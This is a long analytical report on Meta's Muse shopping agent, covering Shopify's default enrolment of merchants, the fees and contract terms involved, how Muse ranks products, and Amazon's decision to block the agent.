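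An encrypted version of Muse would be a stronger assurance than any of these arguments, because it would protect the data even if Meta's managers changed their minds. Zuckerberg said on 21 October that it was coming soon, but until it arrives, users have to rely on company policy.

Meta seems unlikely to openly reverse its promise soon, because doing so would damage trust in the company just when it is trying to persuade people to share more of their lives with it. More plausibly, it would invite users to connect Muse to Instagram for better recommendations, and many would probably accept without much thought. Encryption would not prevent this, since users would have agreed to share the data, and it would not hide the sales records Meta needs to collect its commission.

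## Why Shopify opened its checkout to Muse

Merchants would pay Zuckerberg's planned commission, including many that run their stores on Shopify. Shopify still had good reason to open its checkout to Muse, because it makes most of its money from merchants' sales and can collect it wherever the shopper starts. Muse could already pay at Shopify stores with Stripe's Link, so keeping Shop Pay out of the app would mainly have helped Stripe.

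### Shopify's case to merchants

In a June post, *Selling everything, everywhere, all at once* (2026), Shopify predicted that shoppers would soon expect to buy what they wanted "then and there", wherever they were online, and not just on stores' websites. Merchants would therefore need their products to appear in AI assistants. A merchant enters a product's details once, and Shopify passes them to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and other assistants, keeping the price and stock level up to date.

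Without Agentic Storefronts, each merchant would have to build its own connection to every assistant, as The Paypers noted when the service launched in the spring. A chain the size of Walmart can employ engineers to do that, but a small shop usually cannot. Missouri Botanical Garden's *Agent Instructions*, a file on its Shopify store, explains how an agent can search for products and order them through UCP. The garden probably didn't write any of the software for this, because Shopify builds UCP support into its stores.

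Shopify's evidence that shoppers are moving to assistants is its own growth figures. Orders from AI searches in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly 13 times the number a year earlier, according to Ecommerce Platforms' *Is the Shopify Agentic Plan Really Free?* The multiple fell to about three in the second quarter and was 3.3 in the third. The slowdown looks sharper than it is because the later quarters are compared with a much higher base. PYMNTS's *Shopify President* reported that Finkelstein said in November 2025 that such orders had grown elevenfold since that January.

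Shopify has not published the share of all orders that comes from AI, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a tripling matters much. According to the June post, Omnilux, which sells red light therapy masks, got 3.2% of its revenue from AI channels in March. Shopify chose Omnilux as an example to advertise the service, so the typical merchant's share is probably lower.

The post also says that AI searches using Shopify Catalog lead to purchases at twice the rate of searches using data scraped (copied by software) from web pages. It does not explain how Shopify measured this. The claim is plausible, since an agent with an old price or the wrong sizes will lose some sales, but the figure is Shopify's own and describes its own product.

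Shopify also argues that assistants bring merchants extra business instead of replacing the customers they get from search engines. Its evidence, which Ehsan reported from an earnings call on 5 August, is that visits from traditional search were up 1.3 times over two years. If that means a rise of 30%, this is weak evidence. Merchants' total sales grew by 29% in a single year, so search visits would have grown far more slowly than sales, and assistants may already be taking some of search's share.

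### How Shopify earns from an order

Shopify loses little if a shopper never sees a store's home page, because it charges merchants a subscription for their store software and takes a fee when it processes a payment. A shoe chain, by contrast, makes money by reselling stock at a higher price. It wants shoppers on its own website, where it decides what they see first and can suggest socks to go with the shoes.

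Shopify's third-quarter revenue depended much more on merchants' sales than on subscriptions. Rijo reports that subscription plans were worth $230 million a month at the end of September. That would be about $690 million over a quarter, less than a fifth of Shopify's $3.74 billion revenue. Most of the rest depends on how much merchants sell. Shopify's own payment service handled 65% of merchants' sales by value in the third quarter of 2025, so the company profits directly from most orders.

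Shopify can also earn money from brands whose websites run on rival software. Its Agentic plan, which has no monthly charge, lets these brands list products in Shopify Catalog and sell them through AI assistants. Shopify earns the processing fee on orders that go through its checkout. Executives said on the August call that Shopify underlies sales whether people or agents do the shopping.

### Shopify's rules for agents before Muse

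In July 2025, fourteen months before Muse launched, Shopify seemed to be turning shopping agents away. It added a notice to robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors to a website. The notice began "Checkouts are for humans". It prohibited automated scraping, "buy-for-me" agents and any process that completed payment "without a final review step", according to Modern Retail's *Shopify quietly sets boundaries for AI agents on merchant sites* (2025). Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Adds Guardrails to Control Agentic Purchases* quoted the last words as "final human review step".

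The notice's grammar leaves it unclear whether Shopify meant to ban all "buy-for-me" agents or only those that paid without a review. Shopify's later conduct fits the narrower reading. Ilya Grigorik, a senior Shopify engineer, said at the time that the notice neither added nor removed any rules and was a comment "for curious humans". In the notice, Shopify also directed "legitimate integrators" to Checkout Kit, its software for putting its checkout inside other companies' apps. Developers could therefore build shopping agents if they used Shopify's tools and let the shopper review the order.

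Retail TouchPoints pointed out that such notices are not legally binding, and merchants could replace the default text. Kaziukėnas, who later inspected the Muse app's code, told Modern Retail that the notice was mainly a message to developers who might try to automate checkout on merchants' sites.

In 2026 Shopify began giving agents shopping instructions in a file called agents.md, which it put on its stores. A staff member confirmed in *Llms.txt and agents.md*, a thread on Shopify's developer forum, that this was now the main file for agents to read. The Missouri Botanical Garden's instructions, which mirror that file, recommend that a personal shopping agent install Shopify's Shop software and use it in preference to "screen-scraping", describing the Shop route as faster and more reliable. An agent must have the buyer's consent before it pays. If it cannot get approval at the moment of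 payment, the instructions tell it to send the purchase through Shop Pay, where shoppers can authorise some spending in advance.

Shopify also made its stores easier to use for agents that operate a browser. Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026), an August notice to developers, announced tools that let an agent search a store, change the cart and go to the checkout while the shopper has the page open. Shopify called the usual method of reading a page's code and simulating clicks "slow and error-prone". It still allows browser agents, but only agents it trusts can complete a checkout directly.

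Muse asks before each purchase, which satisfies the policy's requirement for a review. Its browser mode fits the policy less well, because the agent fills in the ordinary checkout form without using Shopify's tools. The Shop Pay partnership would give Muse the kind of connection Shopify had been recommending for over a year.

### What Shopify gains when agents use Shop Pay

Shopify has a commercial reason to prefer its own checkout. EMARKETER made that point in its headline, *Shopify adds AI agent guardrails to protect its business model*. The agency Shero Commerce argued in *The Good Bot, the Bad Bot, and the Next Era of Commerce* that Shopify would lose its main advantage if agents could buy without its payment system. The agency also gave a security reason, which is that fraud checks look for human behaviour, and a store that loosens them for legitimate agents may let fraudulent ones through.

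If Muse types a card number into the checkout of a store that uses Shopify Payments, Shopify still processes the card and collects its fee. Over time, though, Shopify would lose the shopper's habit of paying with Shop Pay. That habit is valuable because more than 250 million shoppers use the service, by Shopify's count, and merchants choose Shopify partly to reach them. A shopper who connects Link to Muse has little reason to open a Shop account as well.

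Shopify could have tried to block Muse, as Amazon did, but its merchants would have lost orders and Shopify would have lost the fees on them. Opening its checkout also gave shoppers a reason to keep their cards and addresses with Shopify. These incentives probably explain the partnership better than Shopify's statements about selling everywhere.

### The fees on a $100 order

Suppose a shopper uses Muse to buy shoes from a US merchant through direct checkout and pays $100 in total. Shopify's processing rate for US merchants starts at 2.9% plus 30 cents, according to Ecommerce Platforms, which took the figure from Shopify's Agentic plan page in July. At that rate, the merchant pays $3.20 and keeps $96.80 before paying for the shoes, postage and other costs. Merchants on other plans may pay a different rate.

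Purva reported that Shopify adds no selling fee for Meta's direct checkout, so the merchant would pay the same $3.20 if the shopper had bought on its website at the same card rate. The charge would be $6.10 on a $200 order, which is roughly the average Muse purchase that Zuckerberg reported.

If the merchant uses another payment company, Shopify charges an extra 2%, as Shopifreaks' *Shopify confirms a 4% fee on sales made through ChatGPT* (2026) reported in January. That would be $2 on this order, on top of the other company's processing fee. It is unclear whether such a merchant could use direct checkout in Muse.

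Returns also cost merchants money, because Shopify does not refund the Shopify Payments transaction fee when a merchant refunds an order sold through an AI channel. If a customer returns the $100 shoes, the merchant refunds the $100 and loses the $3.20 fee.

Merchants pay no selling fee, but that may change. Shopify's terms for Agentic Storefronts, last updated on 6 October, allow it to charge a fee on orders from particular AI channels in addition to its other fees. Shopify shows the rate only in the merchant's account, and it may waive or discount the fee for a trial period. Ecommerce Platforms described this right in July, so Shopify did not create it for Muse.

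Each percentage point would take another $1 from the $100 order. At 4%, the rate OpenAI once charged for orders paid for in ChatGPT, the merchant would pay $7.20 in all. Many merchants could absorb the extra $4 on goods with a large mark-up, but a shop that makes $10 on a pair of shoes after its usual costs would lose two-fifths of its profit.

Executives said on the August call that agentic orders brought "no new fees", but Ehsan noted that they were talking about Shopify's own services for agents, not a connection with Meta, so the statement may not rule this out. In January Shopify had also described sales through Google's and Microsoft's assistants as free of additional fees "for now", according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*. Merchants would be wise to assume that the fee for Muse could change too.

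### Payments between Meta and Shopify

Shopify and Meta have not disclosed the terms between them. Shopify might pay Meta for orders, or Meta might pay Shopify for access to the catalogue. It is also unknown whether Shopify would collect the commission that Meta plans to charge merchants.

Shopify was at least willing in principle to pay for orders. It said in its June post that developers and partners would "soon" be able to earn money when services built on Shopify Catalog led to sales. Meta might qualify, or it might have negotiated a different arrangement.

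Any such payment would probably have to be small unless merchants funded it. In the third quarter, for every $100 of merchants' sales, Shopify earned about $3.14 in revenue and $1.49 in gross profit, the money left after the direct costs of its services. If Shopify itself paid Meta 2% of a $100 order, the $2 would exceed its average gross profit on that amount of sales. A 5% commission, like the one Meta used to charge in Facebook Shops, would exceed even its average revenue. Meta can earn a significant amount from these orders only if merchants pay it, either directly or through a channel fee that Shopify passes on.

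Investors welcomed the partnership without knowing these terms. Shopify's shares closed the day after the announcement about 14% above their price on 16 September. They fell on 3 November after merchants' quarterly sales missed analysts' forecasts, as EconoTimes' *Shopify Shares Fall as GMV and Subscription Gross Profit Miss Forecasts* (2026) reported.

### The risk of depending on Meta

Shopify may be strengthening a company that can later dictate terms to it. Shopifreaks' *Shopify & Amazon block agentic AI bots and begin the war* (2025) quotes Kaziukėnas as writing in July 2025 that every company wanted to own the agent that did the shopping, but "no one wants to be aggregated". He thought Shopify did not want its merchants to become a storefront for other companies' AI tools unless it had partnered with those companies.

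A partnership gives Shopify some say in how Muse pays, but much less in what it recommends. If shoppers get used to asking Muse for shoes, a merchant that objects to a higher commission may be unable to leave without losing too many orders. Meta can also end the arrangement, as Shopify warns in its terms that an AI channel may stop its service without notice. Merchants experienced something like this in 2025, when Meta reversed course on its own checkout.

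When Shopify introduced Agentic Storefronts, it promised merchants that "every customer stays yours" and that every order would appear in their accounts. Merchants can also stop selling through Meta's assistant and continue selling through others. Because UCP is an open standard, no single assistant controls the connection to Shopify's stores.

These are real protections against being locked into one company's software, but they do less about shoppers' habits. A merchant can leave Muse for ChatGPT with a few clicks, but it cannot take along the people who prefer to shop with Muse. Shopify's reply would therefore be much weaker if one assistant won most of the market. "Every customer stays yours" is also an overstatement, because Shopify's terms let Meta use the data it collects directly from Muse's users under its own privacy policy.

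The risk is greater for an individual merchant than for Shopify. If Muse stops recommending one shoe shop and sends its customers to another Shopify store, Shopify earns about the same as before, while the first shop loses the sales. Shopify would suffer mainly if Muse favoured sellers that don't use Shopify or if Meta's commission drove merchants away. Shopify can therefore accept more uncertainty about how Meta ranks products than a small merchant might.

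For now, most merchants could probably leave Muse without losing much revenue. Even Omnilux, which Shopify had picked out as a success, got almost 97% of its March revenue from outside AI channels.

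## What merchants gain and lose by automatic enrolment

Shopify enrolled eligible merchants in Muse on 8 September without asking them first, so those who do not want to take part have to opt out. A small shop may gain extra sales without doing any work, but it is also placed under a contract with Meta that its owner may never have read.

Shopify had been enrolling eligible stores by default for months before Meta joined. Pasilobus' *Your Shopify Store Is Now Inside ChatGPT* (2026), a guide for merchants, dates the default to 24 March, when Shopify announced that these stores' products would be discoverable in AI assistants.

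### Catalogue access and direct checkout

The default covers both catalogue access, which lets Muse show a store's products, and direct checkout. One setting in the merchant's account, "Allow Shopify to manage for me", controls both. Purva explains that while this setting is on, Shopify activates the AI channels it supports, along with direct checkout for stores that can use it.

Pasilobus's account differs slightly: shoppers can pay inside Meta's assistant only if the merchant turns on direct checkout. Purva's account is more specific about the setting and is probably right. A merchant who wants customers to pay on its own website should still check the setting under "Agentic" in the list of sales channels. Turning off Shopify's management there lets the merchant choose for each channel separately.

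| Merchant's choice | Effect in Muse |
|---|---|
| Shopify manages the channels (the default) | Muse can show the products, and shoppers can pay in the app where the store and product qualify |
| Merchant manages them; catalogue access and direct checkout both on | The same for Meta, but the merchant decides about every other channel |
| Catalogue access on, direct checkout off | Muse can show the products, but shoppers pay on the merchant's website |
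| Catalogue access off | Meta cannot read the products through Shopify Catalog, so direct checkout presumably has nothing to sell |

Merchants can turn off catalogue access, but Shopify does not let them opt out of the catalogue itself and still uses their listings for purposes such as its own Shop app. Even with access off, Muse can open a store's website in its browser, like any other visitor.

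A merchant can keep a single product out of AI channels by marking it "Unlisted". According to Pasilobus, this also removes the product from search engines, so it would be a poor choice for most shops. Shoppable ads on Facebook and Instagram are separate and still need Shopify's older sales channel for those apps.

### Which stores and products qualify

Shopify automatically adds a product to its catalogue if the store and the product meet its requirements. Direct checkout is limited to US customers, excludes products such as bundles and subscriptions, and has further requirements for the store. *What is an agentic storefront*, by the marketing software company Klaviyo, lists the requirements for Shopify's earlier AI channels: catalogue-eligible products, a checkout open to guests, and complete, visible terms of service, privacy and refund policies. Klaviyo described the service before Meta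 joined, but Shopify probably kept these requirements. Shopify also reserves the right to decide alone whether a store is eligible.

An enrolled store may therefore be able to sell only some of its products, or none, through direct checkout. A coffee roaster could sell a bag of beans this way but not a monthly subscription, which may be worth far more to it. A British shop that doesn't deliver to the US could not use direct checkout, even if Muse can find its products.

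### Acceptance by staying in

Under the 6 October version of Shopify's Agentic Storefronts terms, when Shopify adds a channel and it is on for a merchant's store, the merchant's "continued participation" counts as accepting that channel's own terms. New channels are on by default, so a merchant who does nothing accepts each new channel's terms. A merchant who objects to a channel is responsible for switching it off.

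An earlier version of Shopify's terms listed only Google's and Microsoft's contracts. By 7 July, two months before anyone could use Muse, Shopify had added Meta's. A merchant who had agreed to the shorter list could become subject to Meta's terms by leaving the settings unchanged.

The merchant remains the seller of record but controls less of the sale. Each channel decides how to describe and present the products. If Muse told a shopper that canvas shoes were waterproof, the merchant would have to handle the complaint and the refund. Shopify disclaims liability for what channels do.

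Shopify may also give Meta personal information about the merchant's customers so that Meta can process orders, report on deliveries, prevent fraud and comply with the law. Shopify can share the data for any other use the merchant has authorised. That authorisation can come from the channel's own terms, so which uses are allowed depends partly on what Meta wrote in them. Shopify can share the merchant's own name and business contact details on the same basis.

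The terms on photographs and product descriptions are broader. The merchant licenses Shopify to copy, adapt and promote this material inside AI channels, and Shopify can pass the licence on to the companies that run those channels. The licence continues even after the merchant switches off a channel or closes its Shopify account. Turning off catalogue access stops Meta from reading the listings through Shopify, but it does not withdraw permission to use the material Meta already has.

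The merchant also promises it has the rights to grant all this. Many small shops use pictures from a supplier or a hired photographer, sometimes with permission to use them only on their own website. Such a shop could break its promise to Shopify without doing anything, because Shopify sent the pictures to a new channel by default. Few photographers would pursue a shop over this, but the merchant carries the risk.

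### The addendum to Meta's seller agreement

Meta's document is an addendum to the Meta Seller Agreement, its contract with businesses that sell through its apps. Shopify is not a party to it. Google's equivalent, the *Shopify Merchant Addendum*, is an agreement between Google and the merchant that overrides Google's general merchant terms wherever the two conflict. Meta's addendum presumably works the same way.

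Automatic enrolment may also subject Shopify merchants to rules that Meta wrote for its own shops. Meta's *Onsite Checkout Payments Features Terms and Conditions* form part of the Seller Agreement and apply to any feature that lets people pay a seller through Meta's products. Unless the addendum replaces these terms, they may now apply to merchants who have never opened a Facebook Shop.

The July date suggests that Meta and Shopify may have intended the addendum for more than Muse. Meta had already presented its checkout button for Facebook and Instagram in March, and the addendum could cover that too. Merchants would do best to look first at what the addendum says about customer data, where Shopify's terms restrict Meta's least. Shopify's terms take precedence over the addendum only on Shopify's own rights and obligations, so they would not protect a merchant in a dispute with Meta.

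### Tracking orders without a website visit

Most online stores measure their sales with code that runs in the shopper's browser, such as Google Analytics or an advertising company's tracking code. This code doesn't run in Meta's direct checkout, because the shopper never loads the store's pages. Instead, Shopify's servers send one message when the checkout starts and another when it finishes, so the merchant can tell that a shopper abandoned the checkout but not where they hesitated.

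The order still appears in the merchant's Shopify account, marked as coming from Meta. In the Shopify developer forum thread *AI Agent initiated orders*, Gagan_Arora asked how software could tell agents' orders from people's and learned that Shopify would treat each agent or platform as a separate sales channel. This should distinguish Muse's orders in direct checkout, but if Muse fills in a store's ordinary checkout form in its browser, the order will probably look like any other website sale.

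Merchants may also misread their conversion rates. Suppose a shop normally gets 20 orders from 1,000 visits, a rate of 2%. If Muse users place ten more orders by direct checkout, the shop has 30 orders from the same 1,000 visits, and its conversion rate appears to rise to 3% although the website sells no better than before.

Merchants do get some new information in return. Shopify's May notice, *A new home for Agentic Storefronts in your admin* (2026), announced a page that shows merchants which searches their products rank for and suggests improvements to their listings. This is useful to shops that want assistants to find them, but it does not replace the details that browser tracking collects during checkout.

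### What the merchant's checkout loses

Merchants put a good deal of work into their checkout pages, adding their own colours, delivery choices and a mailing-list sign-up box. Under the October terms, a channel can restyle the checkout to match its own app, and any of these additions may be missing. A florist who needs customers to pick a delivery date, for example, would have to check whether Muse lets them and switch off direct checkout if it does not.

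Some of the merchant's rules still apply. Klaviyo says a store's own functions for shipping, discounts and checking the cart run as usual in these channels. The losses are mainly in what the customer sees. Zectox, writing in April about Shopify's earlier channels, said trust badges, loyalty widgets and offers of extra products work less well in a built-in checkout.

The mailing list is the more serious loss. Merchants keep the order record, but according to the terms, the marketing opt-in and the handling of abandoned checkouts may work differently inside an assistant. Merchants use abandoned checkouts to remind people who left without paying. A shop that earns most of its profit from repeat purchases might prefer a customer who visits its website to one who buys through Muse and gets no further messages from the shop.

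### Which products Muse recommends

Automatic enrolment makes a product available to Muse, but Meta decides which products the shopper sees. Some evidence of how it decides comes from Profound, which sells software for tracking how AI agents treat brands and says it extracted Muse's shopping instructions from the agent on 25 September. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* that the instructions make it "imperative" for the first five products to come from well-known merchants or websites.

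Under the instructions, Muse must also discard products priced far above or below the normal range for their type. That would remove some fakes and overpriced goods, but it would also hurt a new brand that cuts its prices to get noticed. Other rules favour Shopify merchants by putting brands that sell directly to the public ahead of resellers, and by putting a brand's own store first when a shopper asks for that brand by name.

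Profound also ran 50 shopping requests in a single retail category through one Muse account. On a typical request, Meta's catalogue returned about 60 products from 30 merchants, while Muse's browser visited three sites and found four products at two merchants. Muse then showed the shopper six products, usually four from the browser and two from the catalogue. By these figures, about one in 30 catalogue products reached the shopper, compared with nearly all of the products the browser found.

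The test was small and run by a company with something to sell, and it is unclear how much of Meta's catalogue comes from Shopify. Meta may also have changed the instructions since September. Still, both the test and the instructions suggest that an unknown shop may reach fewer shoppers than promised. Catalogue access still has some value because the browser visits so few sites. A little-known merchant has a better chance of being among the catalogue's 30 sellers than of being one of the three stores Muse opens.

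### Whether Shopify should have asked first

Shopify defends the default by arguing that small merchants need it most. When it introduced Agentic Storefronts, Shopify quoted Lütke as saying, "We're making every Shopify store agent-ready by default". PYMNTS's *Shopify Brings Merchant Catalogs to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Copilot* explained that an assistant that cannot read a product's details may leave it out even when it suits the shopper, and that smaller merchants have the most to lose because they rely on such channels to find new customers. A shop owner busy packing orders may not hear of Muse for months.

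TIC's en la Web's Spanish article *Shopify mete tu catálogo en Muse de Meta sin pedir permiso* ("Shopify puts your catalogue in Meta's Muse without asking permission", 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. It argues that most merchants do not open advanced settings until they have a problem, so they will share their catalogues simply because sharing is the default. It describes this as part of a longer pattern in which merchants moved from their own stores to marketplaces, price-comparison sites and Google Shopping, losing a little control each time.

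In his headline, Manic emphasised "Every New AI Shopping Channel", which is the more far-reaching objection. A merchant who is happy to appear in ChatGPT may not trust Meta, and may trust the next company even less. Under automatic enrolment, Shopify treats one decision about AI channels, or no decision at all, as covering every company it later approves.

Manic also listed the "shopper count" among the things merchants needed explained. Large user numbers can make enrolment look more valuable than it is, because they include people who use Muse for things other than shopping. Merchants can judge the channel better by counting the orders it brings.

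The arguments for and against automatic enrolment both assume that many merchants won't consider the setting. Requiring them to opt in would have left out many who would have welcomed the sales, while automatic enrolment keeps in many who would have refused. Which mistake is worse depends on the drawbacks of enrolment, which differ between catalogue access and direct checkout. Catalogue access mostly shares information that a store already shows on its website, and a shopper who likes a product can still go there to buy it. Direct checkout changes how the merchant measures sales, presents its checkout and reaches customers afterwards.

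Shopify could therefore have shared the catalogue automatically and asked merchants before turning on direct checkout. It would have lost some orders, since many merchants would have ignored the question. The contract problem would remain, because the terms bind a merchant as long as any feature of a channel is on, and catalogue access is one. A short notice summarising Meta's terms, with a button to decline, would be a fairer way to handle this than a changelog entry.

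Shopify's approach was not unusual in the industry. According to eCommerce Fastlane, Google began emailing Shopify merchants around 22 September to say that it had automatically included their eligible products in checkout inside its own assistant. The email also reached merchants who do not read developer notices.

### Defaults that followed in the autumn

On 28 September Shopify extended its tools for browser agents to the checkout. An agent working in a shopper's browser can now change the delivery address, apply a discount code and, with the shopper's permission, place the order. McSaveney (2026) pointed out in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* that merchants did not have to turn this on and that Shopify's documentation describes no way to turn it off. This leaves merchants less choice than the Meta channel does.

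Shoppers keep some control over the purchase because the agent cannot change the contents of the order at checkout or enter a new card number. It can use a card already saved with Shop Pay or leave the shopper to choose a payment method. Merchants may gain from fewer failed orders. In Shopify's tests on its own trial stores, agents with the new tools completed all 60 checkouts in about ten seconds each. Agents that clicked through the pages took nearly three times as long and failed four times.

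These agents use the store's real pages, so pop-ups and age checks can stop them. McSaveney advised merchants to test how their stores behave when software does the shopping. The advice is also sensible for merchants who expect orders from Muse's browser, although it is not public whether Muse uses the new tools.

In October Shopify moved its knowledge base, which supplies assistants with facts about a store, into the main merchant account. Southern (2026) reported in *Shopify Moves AI Agent Knowledge Base Into Merchant Admin* that the knowledge base publishes store policies and contact details by default, and that some merchants who had used the earlier app had to enter their own facts again. Most shops already display this information, so few merchants are likely to object to sharing it, though retyping their own facts may annoy them more.

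### How merchants have responded

Merchants' own reactions are poorly documented. Most published criticism comes from consultants and trade writers, whose readers want advice. These critics may well understand the settings better than the average shop owner, but they do not have to decide whether a few extra orders are worth the loss of control.

One of the few direct statements is a complaint from ChrisBradley on Shopify's developer forum. After Meta joined, he wrote in *Variant Bundles or Combined Listing Inclusion in Agentic Commerce?* that he could not use the feature because "we use a fair amount of bundles". He wanted Shopify to let channels sell a bundle as one product and then record its parts in the order. A Shopify employee replied that other merchants with many bundles had raised the same problem, but could not say whether the company would fix it.

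This suggests that some merchants want the channel badly enough to ask for it, though a developer forum attracts people who are trying to make new features work. An owner who dislikes sharing products with Meta can switch the channel off in a minute and has no reason to post there. There is no public count of how many have switched it off. A low number might mean that merchants approve, or that they have not noticed the channel, which is quite likely while Muse brings most of them few orders.

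## Why Amazon blocked Muse, and what other retailers did

Amazon barred Muse from its site on 20 September, saying it was protecting its customers and enforcing its terms of use. Critics pointed out that the block also protected Amazon's advertising business, one of the largest in the world. The independent businesses that sell on Amazon had no choice in the matter, whereas a Shopify merchant can take its products out of Muse by changing a setting.

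### The block of 20 September

That Sunday, people using Muse on Amazon began to see a pop-up that read in part, "continued access by an unauthorised AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use", according to The News International's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (2026). Muse had been able to shop there until then. The same article describes a test in which the agent bought tank tops from Amazon while other products were in the basket.

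Before blocking Muse, Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant entirely, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Meta denied the requests, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). The exchange was probably short, since Meta had launched Muse only twelve days earlier and, by Amazon's account, had not warned Amazon that the agent would visit its store.

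### Amazon's rules for agents

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) define an agent as any software or service that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously for someone else, which clearly covers Muse. An agent must give its name in the user-agent string, the text that identifies visiting software to a website. It may not imitate human typing, solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, or bypass any measure that limits agents. It must also answer truthfully if Amazon asks on its site whether it is a person or a computer.

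A simpler rule also requires an agent to stay away if Amazon has asked it to. Amazon could therefore refuse Muse without showing that it had done anything wrong, even if Meta made it identify itself on every page. The word "unauthorised" in the pop-up fits this rule best, although Amazon also complained that Muse did not identify itself.

The rules apply to customers who use an agent as well as to the company that makes it. Amazon reserves the right to close accounts at its discretion, so a customer who kept sending Muse to the store could lose their account.

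Amazon had these rules before Muse launched. *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, shows the same wording in force on 11 August, four weeks before the launch. Meta could have read it before sending Muse to the store. Amazon was already in court with Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, over whether such terms can legally keep out an agent that the customer has chosen.

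### Amazon's charges and Meta's replies

Amazon argues that a company that buys from a store on customers' behalf needs the store's agreement. The News International quotes a spokesperson as saying such companies should work openly and "respect service provider decisions" on whether to take part. Amazon had said almost exactly the same about Comet, when it compared shopping agents with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it said respect the decisions of restaurants and airlines. A restaurant has good reason to care who delivers its food, because diners may blame it for a cold meal. Similarly, a customer who receives the wrong shoes from Amazon will probably complain to Amazon, even if Muse chose them.

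The comparison fits Muse less well than it fits a travel agency, because Muse uses one customer's account at that customer's request, while an agency offers an airline's tickets to the public. Still, Amazon has to deal with the result, as an airline does.

The charge that Meta came in without notice or consent is the easiest to decide. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) also reports that Amazon asked Meta to exclude its store and that Meta declined. From then on, Meta knew that Amazon objected to Muse's visits, even if, as Meta could argue, shops do not expect notice of each visitor and the customer's consent should be enough.

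Amazon also says that Muse failed to identify itself while browsing. Outsiders could test this fairly easily, because anyone with a website can send Muse there and read the user-agent string in the server's log. Amazon evidently recognised Muse well enough to show its users a pop-up, but it could have done so without Muse identifying itself, perhaps from the network addresses of Meta's cloud. Meta's launch assurances about passwords and approvals do not address this complaint.

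Amazon and Meta seem to contradict each other most directly over passwords. Amazon said Muse appeared to capture customers' credentials, while Meta says the agent cannot see login or payment details. Both statements may be true, though TechSpot thought they partly conflicted. Even if the AI model never receives the password, Meta stores it and so holds the password that opens a customer's Amazon account, including their order history and saved cards.

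Meta's statement covers the risk from the model but not the risk from Meta's own storage. Public evidence cannot show how secure that storage is, although an independent audit could. The News International also mentioned reports that Muse could read users' messages without their permission. If those reports are right, they weaken Meta's case, because its assurances depend on the permissions working as described.

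Amazon's own terms help Meta's case on orders that go wrong. They make customers responsible for everything that happens under their account or password, so responsibility for a mistaken order by Muse falls first on the customer. Meta can also argue that Muse asks for approval before it buys. In practice, Amazon would still have to handle the return, and the customer might blame Amazon.

Amazon has called the shopping and customer service in Comet, another company's product, "significantly degraded". To make the same charge against Muse, Amazon would need to show that customers returned goods or complained more often when the agent placed the order. One successful purchase of tank tops is also weak evidence in Meta's favour.

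### Advertising and the customer relationship

Sellers pay Amazon to place their products prominently in its search results. A person looking for running shoes sees these ads while scrolling, but an agent can read the same page, ignore them and choose by price, size and reviews. Amazon would still earn money from the sale, but sellers would have less reason to buy ads that no person sees.

Herrera (2026) reported in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that Amazon is worried about losing some of its $68.6 billion in advertising revenue, which is nearly 10% of its yearly total. People familiar with the matter also told Herrera that executives feared agents would weaken Amazon's relationship with its customers. Someone who tells Muse to order more dog food may not care which shop sends it, and may stop opening Amazon's app. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as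 AI Shopping Agents Expand* adds that Amazon could lose control of the data it uses to turn visitors into buyers and bring them back.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that few customers were buying through outside agents because the experience was "still not great, nor more convenient than coming to a retailer directly". If he is right, Muse can't have hurt Amazon's advertising much so far, and the commercial reason for blocking it is the damage it might do later. Morgan Stanley projected in 2025 that agents would account for 10% to 20% of US online shopping by 2030.

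Since July, Amazon has left product names and pictures out of its order confirmation emails because, as The News International explains, it fears that rival AI systems will collect them. This change, made before Muse existed, is better evidence of a commercial motive than the size of Amazon's advertising business. Hiding product names doesn't protect a customer's password or card, but it does stop an agent with access to the inbox from learning what the customer buys. Amazon could fairly call purchase history private, but the customer may have given the agent permission to read those emails.

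The security charges could still be true. Amazon can have a sound objection to another company holding its customers' passwords and also profit from blocking Muse.

### Amazon's own shopping agents

Amazon offers shoppers its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping. Jassy said more than 400 million customers had used it over the past year, according to 凤凰网's *AI购物冲击686亿美元广告生意，亚马逊与Meta重启Muse接入谈判* (2026). Because Amazon owns the assistant, the company can decide where ads appear in it and keep the record of what people ask for. Shoppers who cannot use Muse on Amazon's site have one more reason to try Alexa for Shopping.

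Another of Amazon's tools is harder to reconcile with its complaint about Muse. "Buy for Me", which PYMNTS describes as an experimental agent, orders products that Amazon does not sell from brands' own websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. Amazon is then an outside company whose software enters a customer's details at the brand's checkout, which is much the same position Meta is in with Amazon.

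Some of those merchants had not agreed to take part. Early in 2026, small retailers complained that their products had appeared in Amazon's app without their permission. *The House Rules*, a blog post attacking Amazon's double standards (thesythesis.ai, 2026), claimed that Amazon's agents had copied half a million products from independent retailers without asking. That figure may include products from businesses that were happy to be listed. Amazon replied that the service helps retailers reach new customers and that any business can leave by sending an email.

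Amazon offers to remove merchants who object, whereas Meta refused to do the same for Amazon. But Amazon's complaint that Meta gave no notice is weak, because Amazon also included other people's stores first and let them opt out afterwards. A small shop has to discover that Amazon is selling its goods and then write to ask it to stop, while Amazon had the engineers to detect Muse and block it within two weeks.

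### Agents from Google, OpenAI and others

Amazon blocked AI bots from other companies as well as Meta. In August 2025, more than a year before Muse launched, it added six crawlers to its robots.txt file, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). Crawlers are programs that collect web pages, often to train AI models. Kaziukėnas, who spotted the change, thought it came too late to keep Amazon's data out of AI training.

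That November, Amazon blocked two more of OpenAI's crawlers. One of them, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages when a person asks ChatGPT a question, so Modern Retail (2025) considered the new rules broader than Amazon's earlier ban on the crawler that gathers training data. As a result, ChatGPT may be unable to look up a current Amazon price when a shopper asks for it.

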